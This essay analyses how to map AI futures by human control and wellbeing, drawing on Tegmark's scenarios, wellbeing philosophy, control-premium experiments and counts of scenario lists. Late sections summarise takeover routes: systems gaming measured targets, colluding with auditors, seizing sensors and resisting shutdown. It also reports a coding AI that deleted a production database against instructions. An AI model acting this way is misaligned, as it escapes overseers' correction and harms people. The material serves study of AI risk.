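Control over AI systems can reduce most people's control over their own lives. A ruler has always needed soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them might refuse an order. If AI systems could do all that work and always obeyed, the ruler would no longer need anyone's cooperation. The better the AI followed instructions, the fewer people would be in a position to object. In the two-by-two grid from Imagining the Digital Future, an AI can guard against this danger by declining an order that breaks the law.

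However, an AI that may refuse its owner's orders when it judges them illegal is less controllable, and its judgement could be wrong. Independent courts and several competing overseers could also restrain a ruler, without leaving the decision to the AI. Under those arrangements, each person would have less command over AI, but people would be better able to govern themselves together.

#### Human rulers compared with AI rulers

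A human seizing power might seem better than an AI doing so. A human ruler needs the same air and food as everyone else and probably cares about at least some other people, so they are unlikely to wipe out the population deliberately. An AI with goals unrelated to human welfare might have no use for people. Human rulers also grow old, and their successors quarrel, which gives others a chance to regain power.

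On the other hand, people who seize absolute power may be unusually ruthless. A human dictator can also want revenge or enjoy cruelty, while an AI might be indifferent. The AI's developers would also have tried to make it considerate, and if they had succeeded, its rule might resemble Protector God more than 1984. But if the AI seized power against their wishes, their training failed in at least one important respect. A human dictator's mortality also offers less hope if AI can prolong the dictator's life or keep enforcing the same orders after the dictator's death.

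Neither human takeover nor AI takeover is worse in every case. Which is worse depends on which person or AI takes over and what happens afterwards. Bales sets aside the question of which kinds of disempowerment are bad, but he notes that a cruel dictator losing control of society differs from a democracy losing it. On a map that measures only whether humans or machines are in charge, replacing that dictator with a kind AI would move the dot left, toward machine control, though most of the population would have no say in either world.

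### Getting control back

Definitions of loss of control also differ on whether it has to last. Stix and colleagues say loss of control has arguably already happened under the European code's definition, citing a coding AI that wiped a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The International AI Safety Report counts only cases with no clear path to regaining control, so this incident would not qualify.

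Stix and colleagues grade loss of control on two scales: severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). They use economic loss as a stand-in for both and propose three grades, whose boundaries they describe as inexact.

| Grade | What happens | Economic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain | Less than about $1.4 billion |
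| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering, hard but possible to contain | From about $1.4 billion upwards |
| Strict loss of control | The worst and most permanent harm, such as human extinction | About $550 trillion |

The lower boundary comes from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted this threshold for inflation to $1.4 billion. They convert dollars to a score out of 100 with the formula 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴), which gives the threshold a score of 62. The scale is logarithmic, so the remaining 38 points cover a nearly 400,000-fold increase in damage.

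The team reviewed 130 works to see where published scenarios fall, and found 40 scenarios of losing control. Only 12 described an outcome concretely enough to estimate its cost. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, and even the least costly would cost about $30 billion, so none is a mere deviation. The team acknowledges that extinction may be overrepresented, because its cost is easier to calculate than that of a messier disaster.

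A more serious weakness is that the chart of these 12 scenarios plots one measurement twice. Stix and colleagues found it hard to put a separate economic figure on persistence, so they used the same estimate for both axes, and every scenario falls on the diagonal. The chart therefore can't show a terrible event that people end quickly, such as a one-day power cut across a continent, or a mild loss of control that lasts forever. The team says the two quantities are not always equivalent but thinks they are close enough for these scenarios.

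Persistence also differs slightly from being unable to regain control. Stix and colleagues compare ending a harm to stopping a row of dominoes partway, which leaves the fallen ones down. People might stop an AI from taking over more institutions but never recover the ones it had already taken.

Protector God cannot be placed on this scale because the team considers only harmful outcomes. The team also leaves out gradual human disempowerment because it is too uncertain to quantify. The scale suits emergency planners, who need to know how much damage to prepare for, but it merges control with wellbeing, which a two-axis map is meant to separate.

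Control lost to a superintelligence may be impossible to recover, even in part. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought which holds that if people activate a superintelligence before solving alignment, nobody could ever regain control of it or change its goals. Even if that is right, people might still recover control from other people. On a map that accounts for recovery, that would be a reason to place a human dictatorship to the right of an AI one, even though the citizens of both are equally powerless today.

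### Whether more control is better

Good outcomes are at the top of the chart, but the right side may not be better than the left. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2022, as Chin and colleagues summarise, that control can be direct or indirect and robust or fragile, and that its value depends on what or whom one controls. Self-control is usually good, but control over another person is often bad, most clearly in slavery. Nyholm concludes that some forms of control over AI may also be wrong, particularly control over lifelike humanoid robots.

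Vacek replied in 2023 that limited but still considerable control over AI is desirable. He argues that considerable control over another human is often not wrong either. Bales's example of a basketball coach illustrates this well. The coach's control is limited because it ends when practice does and any player can leave the team. A confined superintelligence could not leave, so the example doesn't settle what people may do to a machine with interests of its own.

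The dispute matters most for the Enslaved God scenario. According to Tegmark, some AI researchers aim for this scenario by default, despite moral worries about imprisoning the AI. The human control that puts the scenario on the right of the map is also a reason to object to it if the AI has interests, but not if the AI is a tool.

Chin and colleagues avoid much of the problem because their definition doesn't require people to control AI systems. People could control their food supply, friendships and governments while AI systems operated independently. Nyholm's argument gives little reason to object to this kind of control, which is closer to self-control. His argument applies more strongly to a surveillance state, where some people achieve their goals by controlling everyone else.

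### Four scenarios in four different orders

Ranking the same scenarios on each quantity shows how much the choice of quantity matters. Conn summarises Enslaved God, Protector God, 1984 and Reversion in a sentence each, so the ranking below fills in some details. It assumes that an elected government runs the AI in Enslaved God and shares the wealth widely, that a small elite rules in 1984, and that the farming communities in Reversion govern themselves. Rank 1 means the most control. The ranks are judgements based on the descriptions and do not come from Tegmark or GLOBAÏA.

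| Scenario | Directing AI | Achieving everyday goals | Sharing major decisions | Regaining lost control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enslaved God | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3= |
| 1984 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Reversion | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Protector God | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3= |

Enslaved God ranks first for directing AI because its people command a superintelligence. The state in 1984 bans only certain kinds of AI research, so it can still use weaker systems. Reversion has no AI to direct, and Protector God has one that nobody can direct. A mapmaker could instead measure how much AI is beyond human control, which would move Reversion from third to first because it has no AI.

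Protector God ranks first on everyday goals because an all-powerful AI works to make people happy. Enslaved God comes next because, in Tegmark's view, a confined AI would achieve less than a free one. People in Reversion can run their own farms and families, but they lack modern medicine. In the 1984 scenario, the state can block almost anything a citizen wants to do. Someone who valued health care more than privacy might reasonably rank 1984 above Reversion.

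For human control over major decisions, self-governing villages rank highest, followed by a large electorate, an elite, and finally a world in which no human has a say. If a small group controlled the AI in Enslaved God, that scenario would fall to the same rank as 1984. Its rank for everyday goals would then depend on the group's goodwill.

A tyrant in Reversion would have only simple tools for staying in power, so the neighbours would have a fair chance of removing him or her. The rulers in 1984 have far better surveillance, and the scenario describes their ban on superintelligence as permanent, but they are still people who can quarrel or lose their resolve. Enslaved God and Protector God tie for last place. Tegmark warns that the confined AI in Enslaved God might break out, and nobody could then overrule it. Nobody can overrule the hidden AI in Protector God either.

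Averaging the four ranks would not solve the problem. Reversion would score 2.0 and Enslaved God about 2.1, which would put a society of farmers almost level with one that owns a superintelligence. 1984 would average about 2.8 and Protector God about 3.1. GLOBAÏA's observation that most scenarios involve surrendering control also depends on which quantity the axis measures, because a scenario can involve surrendering one and not another. Protector God comes first in one column and last or joint last in the other three, so an accurate chart would show it as a line running almost the full width of the control axis.

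## What the wellbeing axis measures, and whether people can fare well without control

Protector God is hard to place on the vertical axis too. Its inhabitants are healthy, safe and happy, but mistaken about who runs their world. Whether the mistake makes their lives worse depends on what wellbeing is.

GLOBAÏA labels this axis in two ways: "how well humans fare", which covers only people, and "how much wellbeing results", which would also cover any machines that can have good or bad lives. A world where contented machines had replaced humanity could score high under the second label and have no score under the first.

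Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean how well a life goes for the person living it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains. It differs from moral goodness, since a donation to charity can be morally good without benefiting the donor. Wellbeing can also be negative, as when someone in terrible, permanent agony has a life worse for them than no life at all. A wellbeing axis therefore needs a zero point, where a life is neither better nor worse than none, and the mapmaker has to decide how much of the chart lies below it.

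### Pleasure, desires and objective goods

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit sorted theories of wellbeing into three types. His scheme is now standard, though *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* proposes a more expansive one. Hedonistic theories hold that the best life for someone is the happiest. Desire-fulfilment theories hold that it is the life that best fulfils the person's desires. Objective list theories hold that some things are good or bad for people regardless of how people feel about them.

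A hedonist would place Protector God near the top of the chart. Conn describes its AI as maximising human happiness, and by that standard a false belief does no harm unless it leads to distress. Keeping the secret may even help, because some people would be upset to learn the truth.

Hedonists disagree about what an AI should maximise. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasure by its intensity and duration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy challenges this view with a thought experiment in which a soul waiting to be born can choose 80 years of a fulfilling human life or the life of an oyster, which feels only faint pleasure but can live as long as the soul likes. If Bentham was right, the oyster's life becomes the better choice once it is long enough, yet many people would never choose it. John Stuart Mill answered that some pleasures, such as reading Shakespeare, are better in kind than others.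 An AI that followed Bentham might keep everyone mildly content for a million years, while one that followed Mill would also have to provide these better kinds of pleasure.

Under desire theories, it is less certain how well people fare in Protector God. A desire is fulfilled when what a person wants happens, whether or not they find out. A novelist who wants people to read her after her death gets what she wants if they do. Likewise, inhabitants of Protector God who want humanity to direct its own future don't get what they want, even if they are sure they have it, while those who only want to raise a family in peace lose nothing. The scenario's position on the wellbeing axis therefore depends on how many people care about self-government and how strongly.

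Some desire theorists would count only desires about a person's own life, which might exclude a wish about where civilisation is heading. A harder problem is that a very capable AI could influence what people want. If it raised children to want only what it planned to provide, a simple count of fulfilled desires minus frustrated ones would go up. Some theorists avoid this by counting only the desires people would have in every outcome being compared. But then desires people develop naturally, such as a new career ambition in middle age, may not count either.

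An objective list usually includes enjoyment, friendship, knowledge and achievement. Protector God does well on enjoyment and friendship. It does worse on knowledge, because the most important fact about the inhabitants' world is hidden from them. Achievement is doubtful, since a scientist who makes a discovery can't know how much help she had. If the list also includes autonomy, or directing one's own life, the scenario does worse on that too.

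The usual argument against hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which could give someone any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels. Protector God is a much milder case because its inhabitants have real friendships and real food, so someone who would refuse the machine could consistently accept the hidden AI. People also become more willing to stay in the machine if they imagine that they have always been in it. The inhabitants of Protector God have always lived under the hidden AI, and they might well vote to keep it if they learned the truth.

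Comparing Protector God with Benevolent Dictator, where the AI rules openly, shows how much the choice of theory matters.

| What makes a life go well | Protector God | Benevolent Dictator |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Near the top | Slightly lower, because some people resent the rules |
| Fulfilled desires | Lower for those who want self-government or the truth | Lower for those who want self-government |
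| Objective goods | Loses some knowledge, achievement and autonomy | Loses more everyday freedom, but people know the truth |

A hedonist would put Protector God higher than Benevolent Dictator. Someone who cares more about knowing the truth than about everyday freedom would put Benevolent Dictator higher, despite its strict laws and the bracelets that enforce them.

### From single lives to a whole world

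Even after choosing a theory of wellbeing, anyone placing a future on the map has to combine billions of lives into one value. Suppose wellbeing runs from −10 to 10, with zero marking a life no better or worse than none. Everybody in an equal world is at 7, while in an unequal world nine tenths of people are at 8 and one tenth are at −2. The average in the unequal world is also 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7, so a chart of averages would put both worlds at the same height. With a population of eight billion, the unequal world would contain 800 million people whose lives are worse than no life.

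| Rule for combining lives | Equal world | Unequal world |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 7 | 7 |
| Person in the middle | 7 | 8 |
| Person who fares worst | 7 | −2 |
| Average, with scores below zero counted ten times | 7 | 5.2 |

Three of these rules are familiar from arguments about income. The last is for people who think preventing suffering matters more than adding to the happiness of those already doing well. The factor of ten is arbitrary.

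Short scenario narratives describe how a typical inhabitant lives, so mapmakers tend to judge wellbeing by that person's life. In Conn's summary of Benevolent Dictator, most people view the strict rules as a good thing. This summary would be accurate whether the rest were mildly annoyed or desperate, and a reader who pictures the typical citizen will place the scenario high on the wellbeing axis in both cases.

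Population size adds a choice between measuring average and total wellbeing. A world of one billion people at 9 has a higher average than a world of eight billion people at 5, but a lower total, 9 billion against 40 billion. The difference matters for Zookeeper, where the AI keeps only some humans alive, and for any AI that looks after people according to a formula. An AI that maximised the average could raise it by discouraging the birth of anyone likely to be less happy than average, and one that maximised the total could raise it by crowding the planet with people whose lives were barely worth living.

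A world's position on the wellbeing axis also depends on when wellbeing is measured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the view that a life which starts badly and improves is better than one which starts well and declines, even if both contain the same total wellbeing. The same could be true of civilisations. A world that climbs steadily from 4 to 8 over a century averages 6, and so does one that sinks from 8 to 4. Most people would much rather live through the improving century than the declining one, but an average puts both worlds at the same point on the axis.

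### Futures without people

Humanity comes to an end in the Descendants, Conquerors and Self-Destruction scenarios, so there is no clear answer to how well humans fare. With no people left, average wellbeing would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

Total wellbeing after extinction is at least defined, and it equals zero. But if the scale includes lives worse than not existing, scores can fall below zero, and Conquerors would rank above Zookeeper if Zookeeper's captives were miserable enough. Growiec and Prettner's economic planner also scores death as zero, the same as life at bare subsistence. In their model, extinction is therefore exactly as good as everyone living at bare subsistence forever.

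The mapmaker could instead rate the wellbeing of the last human generation, which differs widely across the three scenarios. In Descendants, people are proud of their successors, so the dot might go near the top. Self-Destruction would go near the bottom. The position of Conquerors depends on how people die. If the AI killed them suddenly and painlessly, a hedonist would count no suffering.

Most people will find that result absurd, because the victims lost the rest of their lives. Counting that loss would move Conquerors to the bottom of the chart, where most readers expect it, but it would also change what the axis measures. A dot's height would show how people fare compared with how they would otherwise have fared, and the mapmaker would have to define "otherwise" for every scenario. The loss would be larger still if it included people who would have been born later, but philosophers disagree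 about whether someone who never exists can lose anything.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the puzzle with a world containing one person who has a good life. That world seems better than an empty one, yet the empty world is not worse for anyone, because nobody is in it. To judge extinction, we therefore need a view about which worlds are better, as well as facts about how well people's lives go. Such views vary widely. For example, the philosopher David Benatar holds that existing is always bad overall for whoever exists, and on his view an empty world would rank above every inhabited one.

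Futures with no living people are probably most accurately listed in a margin, off the vertical axis. Three of Tegmark's twelve scenarios would go there. Placing all three in the bottom left corner, with no control and no wellbeing, makes the two axes look more closely connected than they appear to be in the scenarios with living people.

### Are the two axes independent?

A two-axis map is useful only if the axes can vary separately. If autonomy is itself part of wellbeing, they can't do so completely.

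A mapmaker might score wellbeing from 0 to 10 as the average of four goods: enjoyment, friendship, achievement and autonomy. A world with no autonomy could then score at most (10 + 10 + 10 + 0) / 4 = 7.5, and a world with perfect autonomy would score at least 2.5. If the control axis measured the same autonomy, the top left and bottom right corners of the chart would be empty whatever scenarios were plotted. The dots would tend to slope upwards to the right, and a reader might conclude that control makes people better off, even though the scoring method produced the slope.

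The two axes overlap less if the horizontal axis measures humanity's control over its future. Philosophers who list autonomy as part of wellbeing usually mean a person's control over their own life. Including it in the wellbeing score would lower 1984, which is on the right of the chart, more than Protector God, where people still choose their own jobs and partners.

Under desire theories, losing control lowers people's wellbeing to the extent that they want control. A society that had stopped caring who was in charge could therefore have very high wellbeing with little or no human control.

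For a hedonist, control affects wellbeing only by causing pleasure or pain, and whether it does so is an empirical question. People with control can change a policy that is hurting them, but they can also start a war that a wiser ruler would have avoided. Mapmakers who want to leave this question open should keep autonomy out of the wellbeing score. Some people will then disagree that the top of the chart shows the best possible life, because they believe a life directed by somebody else can never be the best one.

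### What people give up to keep control

Economists have tested in the laboratory whether people want control for its own sake. This is hard to test because control is usually useful as well. For example, an investor who refuses to hire an expert may enjoy making decisions, or may just be overconfident.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) developed a method for measuring how much people value the right to make a decision, apart from what it helps them gain. A large majority of their subjects valued the right itself.

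In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) asked people to stake their payment on either their own answer to a quiz question or a partner's answer to a different one. Participants had already estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, so the researchers could tell when someone chose the bet they thought was worse. People who cared only about money would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of the decisions. Participants did so in 64.9%, and the average participant was willing to give up 8 to 15% of expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

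An earlier working paper, *The Control Premium* (2012), describes the procedure in detail. The participants, mostly students at the University of Delaware, previewed each logic question for 15 seconds and estimated the chance of a correct answer. They then made ten choices between bets that each paid $20 or nothing. If a participant gave herself a 50% chance and her partner 55%, a bet on herself would be worth $10 on average and a bet on her partner $11, so choosing herself would cost her $1, or about 9%. Because both bets paid the same prize, her attitude to risk could not explain the choice.

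More than 80% of participants behaved as if they had a personal limit on what they would pay for control, betting on themselves whenever the expected cost was below it. The most common limit was zero, meaning that these participants placed no value on control itself. Just over a quarter would pay something for it, and a few would pay to avoid it. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the large majority that Bartling and colleagues found, because the experiments tested different things. Betting on your own quiz answer makes your income depend on your own performance, while a decision right lets you choose what happens.

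The quiz may also have understated the desire for control. Participants saw their own probability estimates when they chose, which may have discouraged them from picking a bet they had just rated as worse. Owens and colleagues found that a separate group of 22 people, who saw the questions but gave no estimates, bet on themselves significantly more often. Without estimates from this group, however, nobody can tell how much of the increase was due to overconfidence.

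The experiments most relevant to Protector God involve algorithms. According to *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship*, which summarises earlier work, people are unwilling to use algorithms that predict far better than they do unless they can have some small effect on the result. People might therefore accept an AI's rule even if it left them very little influence, and the AI in Protector God leaves them only the feeling of having influence.

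Control over humanity's future is also collective, and groups don't always behave like individuals. In laboratory studies, teams that reach decisions smoothly often place little or no value on decision rights for their own sake, while teams that argue, which humanity resembles more, value them very highly.

None of these results shows directly that control makes people's lives better. Paying for control shows that a person wants it, which is enough on a desire theory of wellbeing, but a hedonist would need to know whether the participants who kept control ended up happier. Owens and colleagues similarly note that losing money through overconfidence clearly leaves someone worse off, while giving it up to keep control may not.

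Surveys come closer to measuring wellbeing itself. Across countries, people who feel free to choose how they live tend to be more satisfied with their lives. But countries where people feel free are often richer and more peaceful as well, and satisfied people may feel freer because their lives are going well. The surveys also measure how free people feel rather than how much control they have. A survey in Protector God would find high satisfaction and a strong sense of freedom, which could be mistaken for evidence that self-government makes people happy, even though an AI is in control.

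The quiz participants gave up control of a single $20 payment to another student, for an afternoon, so the 8 to 15% figure doesn't show that people would accept AI rule if it made them 20% better off. Nobody has experienced a permanent loss of control to something far more capable than any human, or the abundance that might come with it. People might adapt within a generation, or they might find the loss harder to bear over time. Existing evidence gives reason to expect that many people would mind losing control, but it can't show how much worse their lives would be.

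### The case for living under a good AI

The best argument for a future under AI rule starts from how little control most people have now. An ordinary citizen has almost no influence over whether countries go to war or which technologies companies build. She can decide whom to live with, what work to look for and how to spend her evenings. Under AI rule she would lose her tiny share of control over civilisation, but a benevolent AI could leave these personal decisions to her, give her better options and keep her children from dying of cancer.

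Human rule has also gone badly for many people. Governments have started wars and let famines happen, often while their citizens had no safe way to object. An AI ruler that cared about people could avoid some of these disasters because it would understand the consequences better and have no rivals to fear or relatives to enrich. Anyone who rejects AI rule because people should govern themselves has to say how much preventable suffering they would accept to keep self-government.

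Defenders can also reply that such a life need not be empty, because people already find meaning in activities that others could do better. Amateur musicians keep playing although recordings of better musicians are free, and parents read to their children although an actor would read more expressively. Friendship, play and learning don't require humanity to be in charge. People whose life's work was curing a disease or reforming a government would lose more, as would anyone who cares whether their work is needed.

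The main objection is that people without control would fare well only as long as the AI kept caring about them. If it stopped, they would have no way to bargain with a superintelligence that needed nothing from them.

A hedonist would see this dependence as a risk to future wellbeing, but as harmless while the AI stays kind and nobody is anxious about it. People who regard security or independence as part of a good life would count it as a loss from the start. Hardly anyone worries in Protector God, because so many people doubt that the AI exists, but in Benevolent Dictator everyone wears a bracelet that reminds them of their dependence.

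The size of the risk matters over long periods. Suppose people have a wellbeing of 9 under a good AI and 6 when they govern themselves. If the AI has a 5% chance each century of permanently turning against humanity, which would reduce wellbeing to zero, then expected wellbeing under it after n centuries is 9 × 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 6 in the eighth century. With a 1% chance per century, it does so in the forty-first. These numbers are invented, and the comparison favours human rule by assuming that it never fails. If self-governing people were as likely to destroy their civilisation or fall under a permanent tyranny as the AI was to turn against humanity, expected wellbeing would always be higher under the AI.

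The comparison therefore depends on whether human or AI rulers are more likely to go wrong, and on whether people can recover afterwards. Ageing and succession disputes bring down human dictators but can also end good human governments, and an AI might be more stable. But an AI that starts with good goals may not keep them, as in Growiec and Prettner's delayed doom branch. The good scenarios under AI rule may also be as hard to reverse as the bad scenarios, which GLOBAÏA calls irreversible.

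An AI ruler that cared about people could offer them a way out, such as a shutdown mechanism it could not disable. That would remove much of the danger, provided people used it wisely, but it would also give them back some control, which would move their world to the right on the map.

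## Published catalogues compared and counted

Anyone can check GLOBAÏA's claim that "most scenarios involve surrendering control" against other published lists of futures, using a method social scientists call coding. A reader writes a rule for categorizing scenarios, applies it to each one, and counts the results. Most of the difficulty is in defining what counts as losing control.

### A list of twelve

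Conn's one-sentence summaries can be coded in a few minutes. The coding below is a judgement based on those summaries, and neither Conn nor Tegmark made it.

AI rules humanity or has replaced it in five of the twelve scenarios (42%): Benevolent Dictator, Protector God, Zookeeper, Conquerors and Descendants. Under the narrowest counting rule, therefore, most of the scenarios do not involve losing control to AI.

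AI has partial control in two more scenarios. In Gatekeeper, the AI can veto one technology. In Libertarian Utopia, the AIs respect human property, though Tegmark notes that they could still get much of humanity's land by persuading people to sell it, for example to save a sick child. Counting both brings the total to seven, or 58%, while counting only one would give half.

A broader rule would also count Self-Destruction, because no humans survive to control anything, and 1984, where a few people rule everyone else. That makes nine of twelve, or 75%. The other three are Egalitarian Utopia, Enslaved God and Reversion, though Enslaved God would also count if a small group kept the AI for its own benefit.

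The futures could also be counted by whether people hand over control or have it taken from them, since GLOBAÏA's word "surrendering" fits only the first case. In one route Tegmark describes to Benevolent Dictator, the AI's makers work out how to make it want a flourishing human society and then give up power to it. In Conquerors, the AI takes control without anyone's consent. Both futures are on the left of the map, although someone trying to prevent either would need to know which kind of loss to expect.

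Two readers can also code the same scenario differently if they work from different summaries. Foro CILAC's *The 12 scenarios in which we could live*, an article from a Latin American science forum, says that humans in Protector God would still be in charge of their own destiny. In Conn's summary, the AI preserves only people's feeling of being in charge. Because the article omits the word "feeling", a coder who worked from it would count four scenarios under AI rule instead of five.

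Innovation Vista's summary of Tegmark's chapter provides a rough check. It sorts the scenarios into five in which superintelligence coexists peacefully with people, four in which something prevents superintelligence, and three in which humanity dies out. The AI's own wishes or actions decide the outcome in seven of the twelve, the same seven in which AI has at least partial control. Less predictably, the summary puts Zookeeper among the peaceful futures with a friendly AI, although in Conn's version the people lament their fate. Readers may agree more easily on who is in control than on how well people fare.

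### A list of 73

*60+ Possible Futures*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, is a much longer list. Its author brainstormed futures with and without artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do, and invited readers to suggest more. Suggestions had to avoid substantial overlap with existing entries and have, in the author's estimate, at least a 0.01% chance of happening. That threshold excludes little, since up to 10,000 mutually exclusive futures could each meet it.

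Despite its title, the list contains 73 futures. The categories in the table are the author's, but the last two columns were coded the same way as Tegmark's list.

| Category | Futures | AI rules or has replaced people | People broadly in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI: people prevent it | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| No AGI: extinction by other means | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| No AGI: humanity takes a different path | 4 | 0 | 4 |
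| No AGI: other factors | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| AGI: people die | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| AGI: life is somewhat normal | 23 | 2 | 14 |
| AGI: people become very different | 11 | 7 | 3 |
| AGI: something optimises the universe | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 73 | 21 | 36 |

The other 16 futures fall between the last two columns. In eight, AI shares power or can overrule people on some questions. In four, humanity dies out, but not by an AI's decision; in one of these, a malicious person uses an obedient AGI to destroy everyone. In the last four, a small group or a single government rules.

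Each row of the next table adds a group of futures to the row above it.

| What counts as losing control | Tegmark, 12 futures | *60+ Possible Futures*, 73 futures |
|---|---|---|
| AI rules or has replaced people | 5 (42%) | 21 (29%) |
| AI also shares power or has a veto | 7 (58%) | 29 (40%) |
| Humanity also ends by other means | 8 (67%) | 33 (45%) |
| A few people also rule the rest | 9 (75%) | 37 (51%) |

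On the longer list, humans lose control in a minority of futures under every rule except the broadest, which gives a majority of one. Several of the decisions behind that majority were close. In "Human retirement", for example, AGI does all the work and distributes the goods fairly, which was coded as partial control by AI. A coder who assumed that voters still set the rules would count 36 losses of control instead of 37, and the majority would disappear.

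Futures without advanced AI make up about a third of each list, 4 of Tegmark's 12 and 22 of the forum post's 73, so the difference between the lists comes from the futures that do have it. Tegmark has eight scenarios with a superintelligence, and people are clearly in charge of it only in Enslaved God. The forum post has 51 futures with AGI, and people remain broadly in charge in 18. One has an AI that proposes policies for humans to vote on, another has an AI that only answers questions, and a third has an AI trained only on science and engineering so that it never learns how to deceive people. Most of these would fit Tegmark's list only under Enslaved God, although few of their supporters would use that name.

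The lists are not independent either. *60+ Possible Futures* credits Tegmark's scenarios as one of its inspirations and includes its own versions of his surveillance state, zookeeper and worthy descendants. GLOBAÏA also used Tegmark's *Life 3.0* as a source. If most futures in each of the three lists lacked human control, that could be partly because two of the lists drew on the third.

### When two futures are really one

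Every count depends on how finely the author divides the possibilities. In two of the forum post's futures, an AGI kills everyone and turns their atoms into paperclips, a stock example of a pointless goal. People fare the same in both, but the futures are separate entries because the AGI is conscious in only one. Two other entries differ mainly in whether the American or the Chinese government ends up ruling the world.

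The comments under *60+ Possible Futures* show how uncertain these decisions can be. A reader suggested an AI that discovers physics beyond human understanding and leaves people alone. The author replied that this was close enough to an existing entry, in which the AI departs for a distant galaxy, but added it as a separate future after another reader proposed something similar. Another suggestion was that a small group with a powerful AGI might install itself as ruler or wipe out everyone else. The author kept only the first outcome, judging the second too unlikely, and so listed the scenario under "somewhat normal" rather than among the futures in which people die.

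Other lists group the same futures differently. *Ranking the endgames of AI development* uses one entry to cover all worlds in which humanity chooses not to build superintelligence or cannot build it. The forum post has 19 futures in which humanity survives without AGI, including a treaty, a tax on catastrophic risk, a series of terrorist attacks and sabotage by aliens. Merging those 19 into one future under human control would leave 55 futures and raise the share with lost control under the broadest rule from 51% to 65%. Merging only the seven futures in which AI kills everyone would lower it to 46%. Either change would alter the share without changing the range of outcomes the list covers.

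Miotti, of the organisation ControlAI, makes the coarsest division, sorting expert opinion on advanced AI into three doctrines. The first is that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will be able to overpower everyone else. The second is that humanity will lose control of superintelligence. The third is that AI will replace much human work but transform the world less completely than the other two predict. Control passes to AI in one of the three doctrines, and to either AI or a dominant group of people in two. The second doctrine covers both human extinction and permanent disempowerment, which other lists divide into a dozen or more futures.

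### Takeover routes

GLOBAÏA's eight takeover routes also increase the share of futures in which people lose control. If 13 of its 26 outcomes, or half, had little human control, adding eight routes that all end with AI in power would make it 21 of 34, or 62%. Even 10 of 26 would become a majority, at 18 of 34. If GLOBAÏA had also added eight routes by which people keep control, 13 of 26 would become 21 of 42, which is still half.

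The differences between routes still matter for preventing a takeover, because different routes call for different defences. Researchers had published detailed accounts of at least seven routes by 2021, and two questions distinguish most of them.

| | One AI system takes over | Many AI systems take over |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities jump suddenly | Brain in a box | Flash economy |
| Capabilities grow gradually | Soft takeoff | Production Web; What failure looks like, parts 1 and 2; Another (outer) alignment failure story |

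In the classic "brain in a box" story, familiar to readers of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a single AI quickly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's, and nobody has time to correct it. Daniel Kokotajlo's "soft takeoff" ends similarly but begins with many AI systems working throughout the economy. One of them gets more computing power and uses it to improve itself, which helps it pull further ahead until it can defeat its rivals.

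In Andrew Critch's "flash economy", several systems become superintelligent within months and agree to divide up the Earth and the space above it. During the first year, many people get free housing and food. By the second year, people depend completely on the machines, which defend their factories too well for anyone to shut the machines down. Production eventually uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to survive. Critch's "Production Web" ends the same way but takes longer, so companies and governments have years to notice the danger and must have strong incentives to keep going.

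Paul Christiano wrote the other three stories. In the first part of "What failure looks like", developers train AI systems to improve measurable targets, such as reported crimes, and the systems become better at improving the figures than at making people safer. People keep giving them more responsibility, and humanity loses control gradually, not at any particular moment. Some people may live on in reasonable comfort.

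"Another (outer) alignment failure story" is similar but ends worse. Its systems learn to make the world look good to human judges. In one early accident, a factory colludes with its auditors and reports excellent results for goods that brought in no revenue. People respond to each accident with a quick fix, such as more sensors, until taking over the sensors becomes easier than improving what they measure. The systems then kill people or leave them powerless so that nobody can interfere.

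In the second part of "What failure looks like", training produces AI systems with a goal nobody chose, such as avoiding shutdown. They obey as long as disobeying would get them switched off. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack sets off a chain of failures, and afterwards the systems are too powerful to remove.

The last story differs from Christiano's other two in where the bad goals come from. Developers can train a system towards the wrong target, or choose a good target and get a system that learns something else. A better target would fix only the first problem. Brain in a box and soft takeoff can involve either problem.

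These three questions, with two answers each, give eight combinations. The seven stories cover seven of them, because three stories share one combination, while brain in a box and soft takeoff each cover two. The missing combination has many AI systems making a sudden jump in capability and pursuing goals that nobody intended. A story for it would be easy to write. More questions, such as ones about competition between companies or how long quick fixes keep working, would produce dozens more routes. But they would all end with AI making the most important decisions, so they would add only a few positions along the left side of a two-axis map.

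### Why authors choose the futures they do

Writers who want to warn people have good reason to describe failure in detail. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* covers a wide range of disasters, including a group called "decay" with at least four kinds: cascading infrastructure breakdowns, unrest caused by job losses, misinformation that destroys shared truth, and the spread of weapons that let small groups do enormous damage. None of these requires AI to take over. Adding the four to Tegmark's twelve futures would lower the share under AI rule from 42% to 31%. But the share in which humans lose control in the broadest sense would rise from 75% to 81% if all four counted as such a loss.

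A more hopeful purpose can produce the opposite result. *How Humanity Might Co-Exist with Artificial Superintelligence* (AuthorX1, 2015) offers four "success" scenarios, defined as those in which humankind continues to exist alongside a superintelligence, so by definition none can end in extinction. The definition is broad enough to include one called the Slavery Scenario.

#### Futures under human control

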